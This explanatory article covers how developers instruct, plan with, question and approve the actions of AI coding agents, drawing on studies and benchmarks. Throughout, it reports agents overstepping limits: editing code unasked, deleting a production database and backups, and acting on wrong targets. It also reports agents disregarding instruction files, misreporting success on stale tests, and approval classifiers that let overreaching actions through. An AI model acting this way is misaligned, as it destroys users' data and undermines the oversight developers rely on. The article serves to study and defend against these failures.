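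A later version, *Towards AI as a Collaborative Partner* (Shi, 2026), describes the taxonomy as validated through interviews with 15 experienced developers. The 2025 paper also reports 15 interviews, but their purpose was to ask what makes a good software engineer and how junior developers and AI agents measure up. The answers broadly matched the four expectations. If these are the same interviews, they give the taxonomy only modest support, because the participants came from the same company as the rule files and the researchers analysed the answers using their existing categories.

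Rule files in open-source projects cover similar topics. According to *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a project's instructions have a median length of 818 words, and 98% of projects include at least one rule. The most common subject, found in half of the projects, is checking the work before declaring it done. An earlier study by Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found security requirements in only 14.5% of 2,300 instruction files.

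### Whether instruction files improve the result

Three experiments from 2026 gave agents the same tasks with and without an instruction file. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured speed and how many tokens (words or parts of words) the agent produced. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) measured success and cost, and compared files written by developers with files generated by an agent. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) ran each task three times under each condition.

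| Experiment | Agents and tasks | Effect on success | Effect on time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lulla and colleagues | Codex; 124 small changes in 10 repositories | Not measured | Median time down 29%, median output tokens down 17% |
| Gloaguen and colleagues, developer-written files | Four agents; 138 tasks in 12 repositories | Up 2.4% on average, not statistically significant | Cost up by at most 19% |
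| Gloaguen and colleagues, agent-written files | The same, plus 300 tasks in 11 other repositories | Down 2% and 0.5%, not statistically significant | Cost up 23% and 20% |
| Khatri | Claude Code and Codex; 17 tasks in 3 repositories | Claude Code 53% to 56%, Codex 59% to 57%, not statistically significant | No general change |

None of the experiments found a clear gain in success. Khatri's was too small to be conclusive, since by his own calculation it had more than a 40% chance of missing even a 30-point effect. Gloaguen and colleagues used far more tasks, but all were in Python, which the models already handled well.

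The agents did read the instruction files. In Gloaguen and colleagues' runs, agents used a package tool called uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. With these files, they also ran more tests and read more files, which raised the cost. Descriptions of the repository's structure did not help them find the relevant files sooner. Khatri examined attempts that had narrowly failed and found that the agents had mostly lacked skills, such as choosing the right design, that facts in an instruction file would not have supplied.

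Lulla and colleagues found that instruction files produced savings, while Gloaguen and colleagues found that they added cost. The experiments differ in too many ways to explain the conflicting results, but either effect is plausible. A file that requires extra checks will slow the agent, but a file may also save time. In one of Khatri's repositories, the file included a warning that the full test suite took over 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the whole suite less often and finished about 24% sooner, although this result rests on only five tasks.

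These results are a reason to keep the file short and limit it to what an agent can't easily learn from the code, such as an unusual command or a folder it must leave alone. They don't show that such instructions are useless, because the experiments judged success by whether tests passed, and tests wouldn't show whether an agent had rewritten a file it had been told to avoid.

Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, measured how often agents follow individual instructions in real projects. They could check 2,053 instructions by turning each into a small program and running it on the commits agents had made under that instruction. On average, agents complied with an instruction in 59.8% of the commits it applied to, but the median was 100%. Agents therefore followed at least half of the instructions every time, but essentially never followed some others.

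A language model wrote the checking programs, and 27 of the 94 that the researchers inspected did not properly test the instruction. Some treated an example in the instruction as a strict requirement, which made agents look less obedient than they were, while others could count an irrelevant commit as compliant, which had the opposite effect. The method also misses instructions that leave no trace in the code, such as "run the linter" (a linter is a program that checks code style). A team that depends on such an instruction should have the harness or the project's automated checks run the command.

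### A specification before and after

The web shop's next feature lets customers check how much money is left on a gift card. The developer's first version is one sentence:

> Add a page where customers can check the balance of a gift card.

An agent could build this page in an hour but leave a serious security hole that lets anyone try thousands of card codes until one works, then spend the money. The agent might also calculate the balance differently from the checkout and show a different amount. The developer's second version addresses both problems.

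> **Result:** A customer enters a card code and sees the remaining balance and the expiry date.
>
> **Wrong codes:** Unknown and expired cards get the same message. After five wrong codes from one network address within ten minutes, refuse further attempts from it for an hour.
>
> **Limits:** Use the checkout's existing balance function and don't change it. Add no new libraries.
>
> **Not included:** Topping up a card or emailing the balance.
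>
> **Finished when:** New tests cover a valid card, an unknown card, an expired card and a sixth attempt. The page and the checkout show the same balance for the same card. All existing tests pass.

The second version leaves the layout and the structure of the code to the agent. It covers the decisions that the agent couldn't find in the repository, and its last part gives the developer and the agent a way to tell when the work is done. It still has gaps. For example, customers in the same office may share a network address, so one person's typing errors could lock out everyone else. The acceptance tests would still pass, because the developer didn't think of this case.

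### Exploring, planning and splitting the work

Before the agent edits anything, the developer has it read the code and report which files it would change, which existing functions it would use and what it is unsure about. The harness should enforce this by withholding write access, because agents sometimes edit code when nobody has asked them to. Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) found in *Sharp Tools* that an agent changed code after 38% of the prompts that had not requested code changes. The limit must also cover commands. In the same study, the agent ran new tests without being asked, which deleted the test log a participant was reading.

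The agent then turns its findings into a plan. For the gift-card balance page, it might propose three steps: "create the page, add protection against guessing, write tests." Nearly any program would satisfy this plan, so approving it barely limits what the agent can build. A useful plan is specific enough for the developer to disagree with. Suppose the agent instead proposes to reuse the code that limits failed logins. The developer knows that this code counts attempts per customer account and that visitors to the balance page have no account, so she corrects the step before the agent writes any code.

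Splitting the work gives her more chances to notice mistakes. The agent can first write the balance lookup and its tests, then the limit on attempts, and finally the page. She checks each piece and saves it as a commit before the agent starts the next. After the last piece, she still has to try the whole feature, because parts that work alone can fail together.

In early 2025, Kumar and colleagues watched 19 developers at Microsoft use the agent in Cursor, a code editor, on 33 open issues in projects the developers had contributed to before. Some gave the agent a whole issue at once. Others divided it into smaller tasks and moved on only when each result satisfied them. The developers succeeded on 38% of the issues they handed over whole and 83% of those they worked through in increments. Those who worked incrementally also wrote more prompts, averaging 11 per issue compared with 7.

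The difference is large, but the developers chose their own strategies. Those who worked incrementally were more likely to read the existing code, which may have helped them however they used the agent. One participant gave the agent self-contained issues whole but guided it through issues that touched many parts of the code. If others did the same, the incremental group had harder issues, and its advantage would be larger than it looks. But some developers started with the whole issue and switched to smaller steps only after that failed. Counting those issues as one-shot would put hard issues in the less successful group.

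The paper does not give the counts behind the two percentages. It attributes 18 issues to participants who worked incrementally and 15 to the rest, but at the reported rates those groups would have had more than the 16 successes it counts in total, so the rates must be based on some other grouping. The study counted an issue as a success if the developer was satisfied with the change, whether or not the project later accepted it. Most participants were new to Cursor, and the agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model several generations behind those of 2026. The study is a good reason to try smaller steps on a difficult task, but it does not show how much they would improve the outcome.

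### Systems built for joint planning

Several research systems give the plan its own place on the screen, where the user can change it directly.

HULA, which Atlassian built into its issue tracker Jira, drafts a plan that lists which files to change and how to change them. The engineer can edit the plan or ask for a new one, and HULA writes code only after she approves it. She then reviews the code before it becomes a pull request. In an evaluation at Atlassian in 2024, engineers approved about four-fifths of the plans, but only about a quarter of the tasks for which HULA then wrote code led to a pull request. Models have improved a great deal since, so these rates are out of date, but they show that approval of a plan can be a poor predictor of whether anyone will use the code.

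Cocoa, also from 2024, lets the user assign each step of a plan to herself or to the agent. She can run part of the plan, look at the result and then change the remaining steps, so planning continues during the work. Its designers built it for scientific research, such as reading and comparing papers. In a laboratory study with 16 researchers, participants could steer the agent better than with a chat-based system and found Cocoa no harder to use.

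Microsoft's Magentic-UI (2025) handles tasks on the web and can write and run code. The user can add, delete or rewrite steps in its plan, and the agent starts only once she accepts the plan. On a set of general research questions, its success rate rose from about 30% when it worked alone to 52% with a simulated user. That user had information about how to solve the tasks, so the gain does not isolate the effect of editing the plan.

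For the gift-card page, a developer can get much of the same benefit with a text file. The agent writes its plan there, she edits it, and both update it after each piece of work.

### When advance work fails

Planning can take more time than it saves. All the numbers here are invented. In the first estimate of the previous section, the task had a 0.3 probability of needing a 40-minute repair. If 12 more minutes of planning lower that probability to 0.1, they save an average of 0.2 × 40 = 8 minutes, so the developer loses four minutes overall. In the legacy code, where a repair takes 70 minutes, the same planning lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.2 and saves an average of 21 minutes, so she gains nine minutes overall. If a fault that escapes into the payment code takes 3,000 minutes to trace and fix, preventing one such fault in every hundred tasks saves an average of 30 minutes per task,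 which would justify up to 30 minutes of planning for each.

Planning cannot bring out every requirement, because people notice some only when they see a wrong result. Developers in Kumar and colleagues' study supplied their own knowledge of the project in 49% of prompts asking for new code and in 65% of those asking the agent to improve code it had already written.

Instructions also go out of date. Suppose the web shop moves its tests to a new folder, but the instruction file still gives the old command. The agent runs the few tests left behind, sees them pass and reports success. Nothing in the file shows that the command is wrong. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) points out that these files also have no built-in way to confirm that an agent followed them. A team can reduce the problem of outdated instructions by updating the file in the same pull request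 as the code it describes, and by having an automated job run every command in it. Instructions that repeat what the code already shows are best deleted, since they add nothing and can become wrong.

The agent may also depart from a plan the developer has approved. Approval usually just makes the harness let the agent edit files, including files the plan doesn't mention. Sometimes departing from the plan is sensible, for example when the login code can't be adapted for the balance page. The developer can ask the agent to stop and report whenever it can't carry out a step as agreed, but this too is only an instruction, which the agent may not follow. If the agent has write access only to the files named in the plan, it has to ask before changing any others. After each piece, the developer can also compare the list of changed files with the plan, which takes a few seconds and doesn't depend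 on the agent's account of what it did.

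## Deciding when the agent should stop and ask

Even with a plan, a coding agent faces choices the developer hasn't made. For each one, it can look for the answer, guess, or stop and ask. Asking about everything leaves the developer doing much of the work, but an agent that never asks may build the wrong thing or delete the wrong file.

### Three reasons to stop

The examples are again fictional. A request may be ambiguous. For example, the developer asks for a list of gift cards "sorted by date", which could mean the purchase date or the expiry date. The agent can detect this by writing down both readings and checking whether they would produce different lists. If they would, it searches the repository for an answer, such as another page that already sorts cards, and asks the developer only if it finds no answer.

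The agent may also lack authority for an action it is able to take. For example, its tests might fail because the shared test database contains 200 old cards. Its password would let it delete them, but nobody has given it permission. Before deleting them, it should check whether the request covers deletion and includes these cards, whether they belong to someone else, and whether the developer could restore them. The harness can do part of this check with a list of protected data.

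New evidence can cast doubt on an agreed plan. The plan for the balance page uses the checkout's balance function, but the agent finds that calling it reserves the card for ten minutes, so a customer who checked her balance couldn't then pay. The request was clear and the agent has permission to continue, but the developer approved the plan without knowing about the reservation. Such problems are easier to detect if the plan lists its assumptions. There may also be a problem with the plan if a test still fails after several repairs or the change spreads to files the plan doesn't name.

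Developers want agents to check in at similar points. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% wanted a pause when instructions were ambiguous, and 65% wanted one before the agent changed critical, production or security-sensitive code. Among respondents who stepped in when agents changed more than requested, 59% wanted a check-in when the agent deviated from the plan, compared with 34% of other respondents.

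A useful question gives the developer enough information to answer it without investigating the code herself. It states what the agent found, the options and their consequences, a recommendation, and what the agent will do until she answers.

> The plan uses the checkout's balance function, but calling it reserves the card for ten minutes. I can write a separate function, but then two pieces of code would calculate the balance. Or I can add a way to skip the reservation, which means changing checkout code you told me to leave alone. I recommend the second, because both pages would always show the same amount. Until you answer, I'll work on the limit on wrong codes.

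If the agent asked only "How should I handle the balance function?", she would have to discover all of this herself. When the agent asks for authorization, it also has to state exactly what the action would affect and how, for example "permanently delete the 200 cards created before 1 March from the shared test database".

### When a question is worth the interruption

In mixed-initiative interaction, either the person or the program can take the lead. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, explains how a program can decide when to do so. Its example is LookOut, which read a user's email and could help schedule meetings. LookOut estimated how likely the user was to want this help, then compared the expected value of acting, asking and doing nothing.

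The same reasoning gives a rule for coding agents. Let *p* be the probability that the agent's best guess is wrong, *L* the time lost if it continues on a wrong guess, and *c* the cost of interrupting the developer. Guessing costs *p* × *L* on average. Asking costs *c*, provided the answer settles the matter. The agent should therefore ask when

*p* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that misreading a request wastes 40 minutes and asking a question takes 5. If the chance of misreading is 30%, the expected loss from continuing without asking is 0.3 × 40 = 12 minutes, so the agent should ask. At 10%, the expected loss is 4 minutes, so the agent should continue. The break-even chance is 5 / 40 = 12.5%.

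Asking doesn't always prevent the error, because the developer may not know the answer or may misunderstand the question. If the answer prevents the error only half the time, asking at a 30% chance of error saves 6 minutes on average and is barely worthwhile. The agent can often reduce *p* by reading another file, which takes none of the developer's attention, so it should try that first.

For an irreversible action, *L* may be very large. If deleting the wrong data would lose 3,000 minutes of work, a five-minute question is worthwhile whenever the chance of error exceeds about 0.17%. No agent can reliably tell a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk, so a team should require the agent to ask before every irreversible action, whatever its confidence.

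Asking also causes a longer delay when nobody is there to answer. Suppose the 30% doubt arises at one in the morning, and stopping would leave the developer waiting an hour for the work the next day. Continuing would still lose her an expected 12 minutes. If she can undo the result, the agent should continue and state its assumption at the top of its summary. It should leave any irreversible step until she returns, and meanwhile finish the work that doesn't depend on that step.

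Asking several questions together takes less of the developer's time per question. If four of the five minutes go on switching attention and one on answering, three separate questions take 15 minutes and a batch of three takes 7. Asking about the doubt with a 10% chance of error saves an expected 4 minutes, which doesn't justify a separate interruption but does justify adding one minute to a batch. Holding a question back to fill a batch can waste a lot of time, though, if the agent builds on a guess while it waits.

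### Ambig-SWE: removing details from known bugs

The rule helps only if the agent notices that something is missing. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 500 reports of real problems in 12 Python projects. The reports came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark whose makers had checked that each report had enough information to solve the problem. A language model then shortened each report, keeping the general problem and removing the details needed to fix it.

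The researchers compared three conditions. In the first, the agent received the full report. In the second, it received only the short version and could not ask questions. In the third, it received the short version and could question a simulated user, a language model that had the full report and the locations of the files to change. The simulated user answered only from this information and otherwise said it didn't know. The instructions in the third condition told the agent that details were missing and that it had to ask.

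All six models solved significantly more problems when they asked questions than when they didn't, but still significantly fewer than with the full report. The largest relative improvement from asking questions was 74%. With questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on full reports, Claude Sonnet 3.5 reached about 80%, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%.

Reaching 89% of the success rate on full reports is different from recovering 89% of the drop caused by missing details. For example, if an agent's success rate were 60% on full reports, 45% on short ones and 53.4% on short ones when it could ask questions, it would reach 89% of the full-report rate but recover only 56% of the drop. The paper is also inconsistent about its two newest models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen 3 Coder. Their success rates with questions are below 50% in the text, but one of the tables implies rates above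 50%.

A separate experiment measured whether agents noticed the gaps. Each agent received either a full or a short report, and instructions that encouraged questions to varying degrees. The researchers recorded whether the agent asked anything in its first three turns.

| Model | Neutral instructions: didn't ask when details were missing | Neutral: asked when nothing was missing | Strong encouragement: didn't ask when details were missing | Strong: asked when nothing was missing |
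|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 improved on both measures when the models were encouraged more strongly to ask questions. Llama asked about nearly everything, and DeepSeek-V2 asked less. Developers therefore can't assume that adding "ask if anything is unclear" to an instruction file will make an agent ask at the right moments.

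Missing information may be harder to notice in real requests than in these short reports, which had lost most of their code and error messages. Vague reports by real users tend to keep more of that detail, so a request may look complete but lack one important fact.

### Tests on models from 2026

Two benchmarks from 2026 test newer models on related problems, but their tasks and conditions for asking differ from those in Ambig-SWE, so neither replicates it.

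*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) has 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries. For each task, annotators removed, obscured or contradicted three to five pieces of information that the agent could not find elsewhere. The agent could ask a simulated person, who answered only questions aimed at one of those pieces.

When given all the information, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks and 69% of the software tasks within three attempts. These rates fell to 39% and 9% when it had to decide for itself when to ask (the paper's text gives slightly different figures for the best model). GPT-5.4's rates fell from 86% to 17% on database tasks and from 67% to 1% on software tasks.

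The pass rates make the agents look worse at asking than they were, because a task could succeed only if the agent resolved every gap. An agent that finds each of four gaps with a probability of 0.6 finds all four only 13% of the time. Trinh and colleagues therefore also measured precision (*P*), the share of questions that addressed a real gap, and recall (*R*), the share of gaps the agent resolved. They combined the two as

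2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

An agent that resolves 80% of the gaps by asking 50 questions, only 8% of them useful, scores 14.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 57.5% on database tasks and 29.9% on software tasks, where it resolved only about a third of the gaps.

Many of the gaps became visible only once the agent started working. When Claude Opus 4.6 could ask questions but couldn't inspect the database or run queries, its recall on the database tasks fell from 61% to 11%. An agent that asks its questions before looking at anything would therefore miss most of these gaps.

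*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 100 tasks based on paid software jobs from the freelance platform Upwork. Agents were told to clarify the request before writing any code, so the benchmark doesn't measure whether they ask unprompted. After questioning a simulated client, each agent built the software in one run and answered questions about the requirements in another. GPT-6 Astra did best, scoring 87.5% on the requirement questions and passing every test on 67% of the projects.

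Across nine models, those that scored higher for understanding also tended to score higher for the software. Stronger models may be better at both, so the correlation doesn't show how much the questions helped. GPT-6 Astra had also identified the requirements in the original conversations between clients and freelancers, which may have given it an advantage. Good understanding didn't guarantee working software, since a third of GPT-6 Astra's projects failed at least one test.

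### UnderSpecBench: unclear targets and limits

A wrong guess can do more damage when the agent operates live systems. In 2026, an agent working on a test environment at the company PocketOS reportedly deleted the production database and its backups. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, built UnderSpecBench to study how agents handle unclear instructions for operations tasks such as deleting old branches, rolling back releases and restarting services.

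The benchmark has 69 tasks, each with 32 versions of the instruction. The versions differ in how clearly they state the intended action, how precisely they identify its target and how much harm a mistake could do. The files, tools and correct action stay the same. A program compares the system before and after each run and records whether the agent changed the wrong object, changed a protected one or did more than the task required. The agent ran with permission prompts turned off, so nothing stopped it from acting.

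Agents crossed at least one of these boundaries in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, depending on the combination of model and harness. Across all runs, including those in which the agent did nothing, the range was 27.0% to 46.3%. DeepSeek V4 in the OpenCode harness had the lowest rate among runs with an action but the highest among all runs, because it acted far more often than the other combinations.

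An unclear target hurt the agents' performance most. When the instruction named the target exactly, 68% of their actions were correct and within bounds. With the vaguest descriptions, only 9% were, yet agents still acted in about 60% of runs. They were almost as likely to act when a mistake could affect a shared or production system (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%).

Questions followed a similar pattern. Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code asked more often as the target became less clear, but higher stakes raised how often it asked only from 42% to 47%. Ji and colleagues suggest that an unclear target gives the agent something concrete to ask, such as which of three branches to delete, while danger alone does not. In the rule's terms, the agents responded to one source of *p* but barely responded to *L*.

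How often the agent asked also depended on the harness. The model Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex but only 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after an analysis or a trial run. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by giving the model a dedicated question tool, but they didn't test this separately.

The tests included small, cheap models such as Claude Haiku 4.5, and stronger models may be more careful. The rates don't predict accidents at firms that require approval for dangerous commands. But they give teams that let agents act without approval a good reason to name the exact target in every request and to block irreversible actions in the harness.

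### How often agents ask in practice

In real sessions, developers correct agents far more often than agents ask questions. Baumann and colleagues found that in the Claude Code sessions of SWE-chat's second version, the agent stopped to ask for clarification in 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, depending on how much of the committed code it had written. Users interrupted it in 4.5% of turns and pushed back against its response in 45.7%.

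A question can prevent pushback only if the developer already has the missing information, the agent can notice that it is missing, and her answer would change what the agent does. Some pushback doesn't meet these conditions, because pushback includes any correction, rejection or report that something doesn't work. If a developer writes "it's still crashing", the agent has usually made a technical mistake that she couldn't have warned it about. She may also change her mind, or notice a requirement only when she sees the result. The amount of pushback therefore doesn't show that agents should ask about 15 times as often.

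Preventing pushback can take more of a developer's time than it saves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer pushes back in 46 of 100 turns and that a question could have prevented 15 of these cases. The agent can't tell in advance which turns these are, so it asks in 40 turns and prevents 12 cases. At five minutes each, the questions take 200 minutes. If each case of pushback would have taken 10 minutes, asking saves 120 minutes and the developer loses 80 on balance. If each would have taken 20 minutes, asking saves 240 and she gains 40.

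The 45.7% is uncertain because a language model labelled the messages. On 100 messages that people had also labelled, the model agreed with them 79% of the time on whether a message was pushback.

Anthropic found far more questions in its own data on Claude Code, which covered 500,000 interactive sessions, according to a caption reprinted by MarketNews. On the most complex goals, Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted in 7.1%, according to a summary by the software company Cosmic.

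The 16.4% applies only to turns with the most complex goals, while the 3% is an average over all turns, including simple ones such as saving a commit. Even within SWE-chat, agents asked more often in turns that involved writing code (6.8%) than in those that involved understanding or testing it (2.7%). The users also differ, since SWE-chat covers only open-source developers who chose to publish their sessions. Baumann and colleagues found the gap surprising, and these differences may not explain all of it.

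Rates per session also differ from rates per turn. If an agent asks in 3% of turns, and each turn is independent, a ten-turn session has a 26% chance of containing at least one question. Anthropic also reports that its own staff intervened 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. That figure counts human interventions, so it doesn't measure how often Claude asked, and it could fall simply because sessions had fewer turns.

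### Whether questions just move work to the developer

Every question takes some effort from the developer, and sometimes the agent could have found the answer itself. In Ambig-SWE, Llama 3.1 got the locations of the files to change from the simulated user in 30% of problems, although it could have found them by searching the code. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 12%. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about implementation details that the person reporting a bug wouldn't know.

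Asking more questions didn't reliably bring more useful information. Qwen 3 Coder asked an average of six questions per problem and Claude Sonnet 4 asked four, but they obtained nearly the same amount of information by the researchers' measure. Vijayvargiya and colleagues attribute this to Claude reading the code first and asking only about what it couldn't find there. Even good questions didn't shorten the agent's own work. Claude Sonnet 4 took an average of 75 steps with questions and 65 without.

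Agents can also learn to ask better questions. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model with rewards for resolving gaps without asking irrelevant questions. The model asked better questions and completed more tasks, including in a type of work it hadn't trained on. *Asking What Matters* (2026) also studies this kind of training, partly to reduce the burden on users.

Timing also affects how much questions disrupt developers. In SWE-chat, 14.7% of the turns that users interrupted had reached the point where Claude Code finishes its plan and prepares to edit, a step that makes up only 0.1% of all tool calls. Many developers are evidently paying attention then, so a batch of questions would disrupt them little. In the Upwork conversations behind SWE-Clar, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation. The rest came up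 later, so an agent allowed to ask only before it starts coding would have to guess at some of them.

None of these benchmarks measures the time real developers spend answering. Simulated users respond immediately and lose no concentration, so the benchmarks understate the burden of each question. A team can collect the missing data by recording how long each answer takes and whether it differs from the agent's recommendation. If developers reject the recommendation in only one of 20 questions of a certain kind, *p* is about 5%. With a possible loss of 40 minutes, each question then saves 2 minutes on average but takes 5 minutes of a developer's time, so the agent should stop asking questions of that kind. Before changing the setting, the team should check a few of the answers, because developers may have accepted the recommendations without reading them.

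## Approving actions and stepping in while the agent works

Developers can approve an agent's actions without reading them, just as they can accept its recommendations without reading them. When an agent asks permission to run a command, the developer has to judge what the command will do, often while busy with something else. A team can have the developer answer every prompt, show the developer only the risky ones, let a second model answer them, or remove the prompts and run the agent in an environment where it can do little harm.

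### Four arrangements for permissions

| Arrangement | What the developer sees | What it blocks | What she can undo | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | A prompt before nearly every edit, command or network request | Whatever she refuses | Edits to files in the project's history, but not deleted data or sent messages | Harmful actions she approves in haste or misunderstands |
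| Approval by risk class | Prompts for risky actions only | Forbidden actions, and whatever she refuses | The same | Harmful actions that the rules treat as safe |
| Automatic approval by a separate model | Few prompts, mostly after repeated refusals | Actions the model judges dangerous or outside the request | The same | Dangerous actions the model allows, and harmless ones it refuses |
| Free action in an isolated environment | The result, and a log if she opens it | Anything outside the boundary | Nearly everything inside, by discarding the environment | Wrong code, gaps in the boundary, and faults she copies out with the result |

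Claude Code's Manual mode comes close to requiring approval for every action. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the harness stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. The developer has full authority, but she has to work out what each command would do from its text.

Under approval by risk class, the harness uses rules to decide which actions need approval, like the web shop's settings for the discount-code bug. The rules can also forbid actions, such as deleting production data. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes similar rules for Codex's network access within the company. Codex can reach expected destinations, needs approval for unfamiliar ones, and cannot reach those on a blocked list.

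Such rules are easy to get slightly wrong. The Claude Code mode that accepts file edits without a prompt also lets the agent delete files in the project folder. The developer can recover a deleted file from the project's history only if she had committed it. *Hedwig* (2026) presents a prototype that uses a developer's behaviour, such as the commands she rejects and the plans she corrects, to learn when to ask. The prototype had not yet been tested with users, and a system that learns from approvals could also learn from those given carelessly.

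Claude Code's auto mode hands most approvals to a separate model, which Anthropic calls a classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that reading files and editing them inside the project need no check, while shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve something. A fast check errs towards blocking, and a slower one reconsiders the actions it flags. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to the developer.

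The classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions in a set of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff. It allowed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user authorised, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a request to "clean up" a pull request does not authorise overwriting the project's history.

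In an isolated environment, limits on what the agent can reach replace most of the approval prompts. OpenAI distinguishes the sandbox, which determines what Codex can technically do, from the approval policy, which determines when it must ask. For the web shop, the sandbox might be a container with a copy of the code, made-up customer data and no production passwords. If the agent deletes everything in it, the developer throws the container away and loses only the work since the last commit. Setting this up takes effort, and Anthropic notes that each new capability needs further configuration.

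Teams can combine these arrangements. Codex works freely inside its sandbox and requests approval to go beyond it. The user answers by default, but a team can send eligible requests to a reviewer model instead. OpenAI keeps this reviewer separate from the working agent because that agent's training rewards finishing the task, which pushes it to treat a limit as an obstacle to get around.

### Judging a command by its effects

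Reading a command carefully does not always reveal what it will do. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a routine command that clears out old build files and rebuilds the program. The command deletes only the build folder in one project but deletes the source code and its history in another with a different build file, even though the approval prompt would look the same in both.

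The Caper system saves a snapshot of the agent's container and runs the command there with the network cut off. An approving model then reads a short report of which files changed, which secrets the command read and which connections it attempted. If the model approves, the changes stay. Otherwise Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool destroys a protected file. Each task had a twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. With Caper, 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% for six existing systems, and Caper blocked 1.0% of the twins. When the same approving model read the whole conversation but no report of the command's effects, 17.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and the model blocked 61.8% of the twins, which were legitimate work.

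Under Claude Code's auto mode, one of the six systems, 62.7% of dangerous tasks ended in harm. Replacing its classifier with Caper in the same harness cut this to 6.9%. But the researchers ran both with another company's model as the agent and a third company's as the approver, so these are not error rates for the product Anthropic ships. They had also built the tasks around the weakness that Caper addresses. On SABER, another group's benchmark, the gap was smaller, with 14.8% of tasks ending in harm under auto mode and 10.0% with Caper.

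One of the other systems let each command finish, then showed the agent what had changed so that it could undo the damage. In 36 of the 102 dangerous runs, the agent undid nothing, and 33 of those runs ended in harm. Undo helps only if someone notices the change, and restoring a snapshot can't reverse the leak of a password that has already been sent outside the container.

A developer can apply the same idea by hand to a few important commands. Before letting the agent change the structure of the shop's database, she can have it run the command on a copy and compare the number of tables and rows before and after. In one of the Caper tasks, a database update also deleted three tables, and the approving model blocked it because the file had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes.

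### How closely developers look at prompts

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers on how often they approved each of seven types of agent action without close review. They found that 64% often did so for at least one type. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, outside services or connected tools.

Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest. The difference is not statistically significant, but the sample is too small to rule out a moderate one in either direction (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.41 to 1.42). Developers who inspected diffs did look more closely than others at four types of action, including destructive commands.

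Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This doesn't show that learning about incidents makes people careless, because some may have formed their habits before hearing about the incidents, or may rely on watching the agent's output instead.

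These figures are self-reported, and the links between them may not be causal. The 64% also includes developers who aren't careless, such as those who approve web searches with little scrutiny but study every deletion. Approving a familiar, harmless command at a glance is reasonable. The survey didn't ask which actions people had approved in advance through their settings. More worryingly, developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to review actions less closely and showed no sign of using more safeguards to compensate. Only 20% of respondents logged or audited what their agents did, so most could not easily check it afterwards.

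In Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code usage records, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. On this reading, new users rarely need to interrupt because they approve each step, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

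The figures fit that interpretation but don't establish it. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default, and Anthropic notes that some users may have been changing the settings to suit their preferences. People who found the agent unreliable may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session, which would leave a more trusting group. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), but 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much, so not every interruption is a correction. The data also cannot show whether anyone was watching the 91% of turns that ran uninterrupted.

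### Anthropic's case for automatic approval

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default on its individual and team plans, and it has since become the starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the reasons. Its evidence comes from tests that Anthropic ran or commissioned on its own product.

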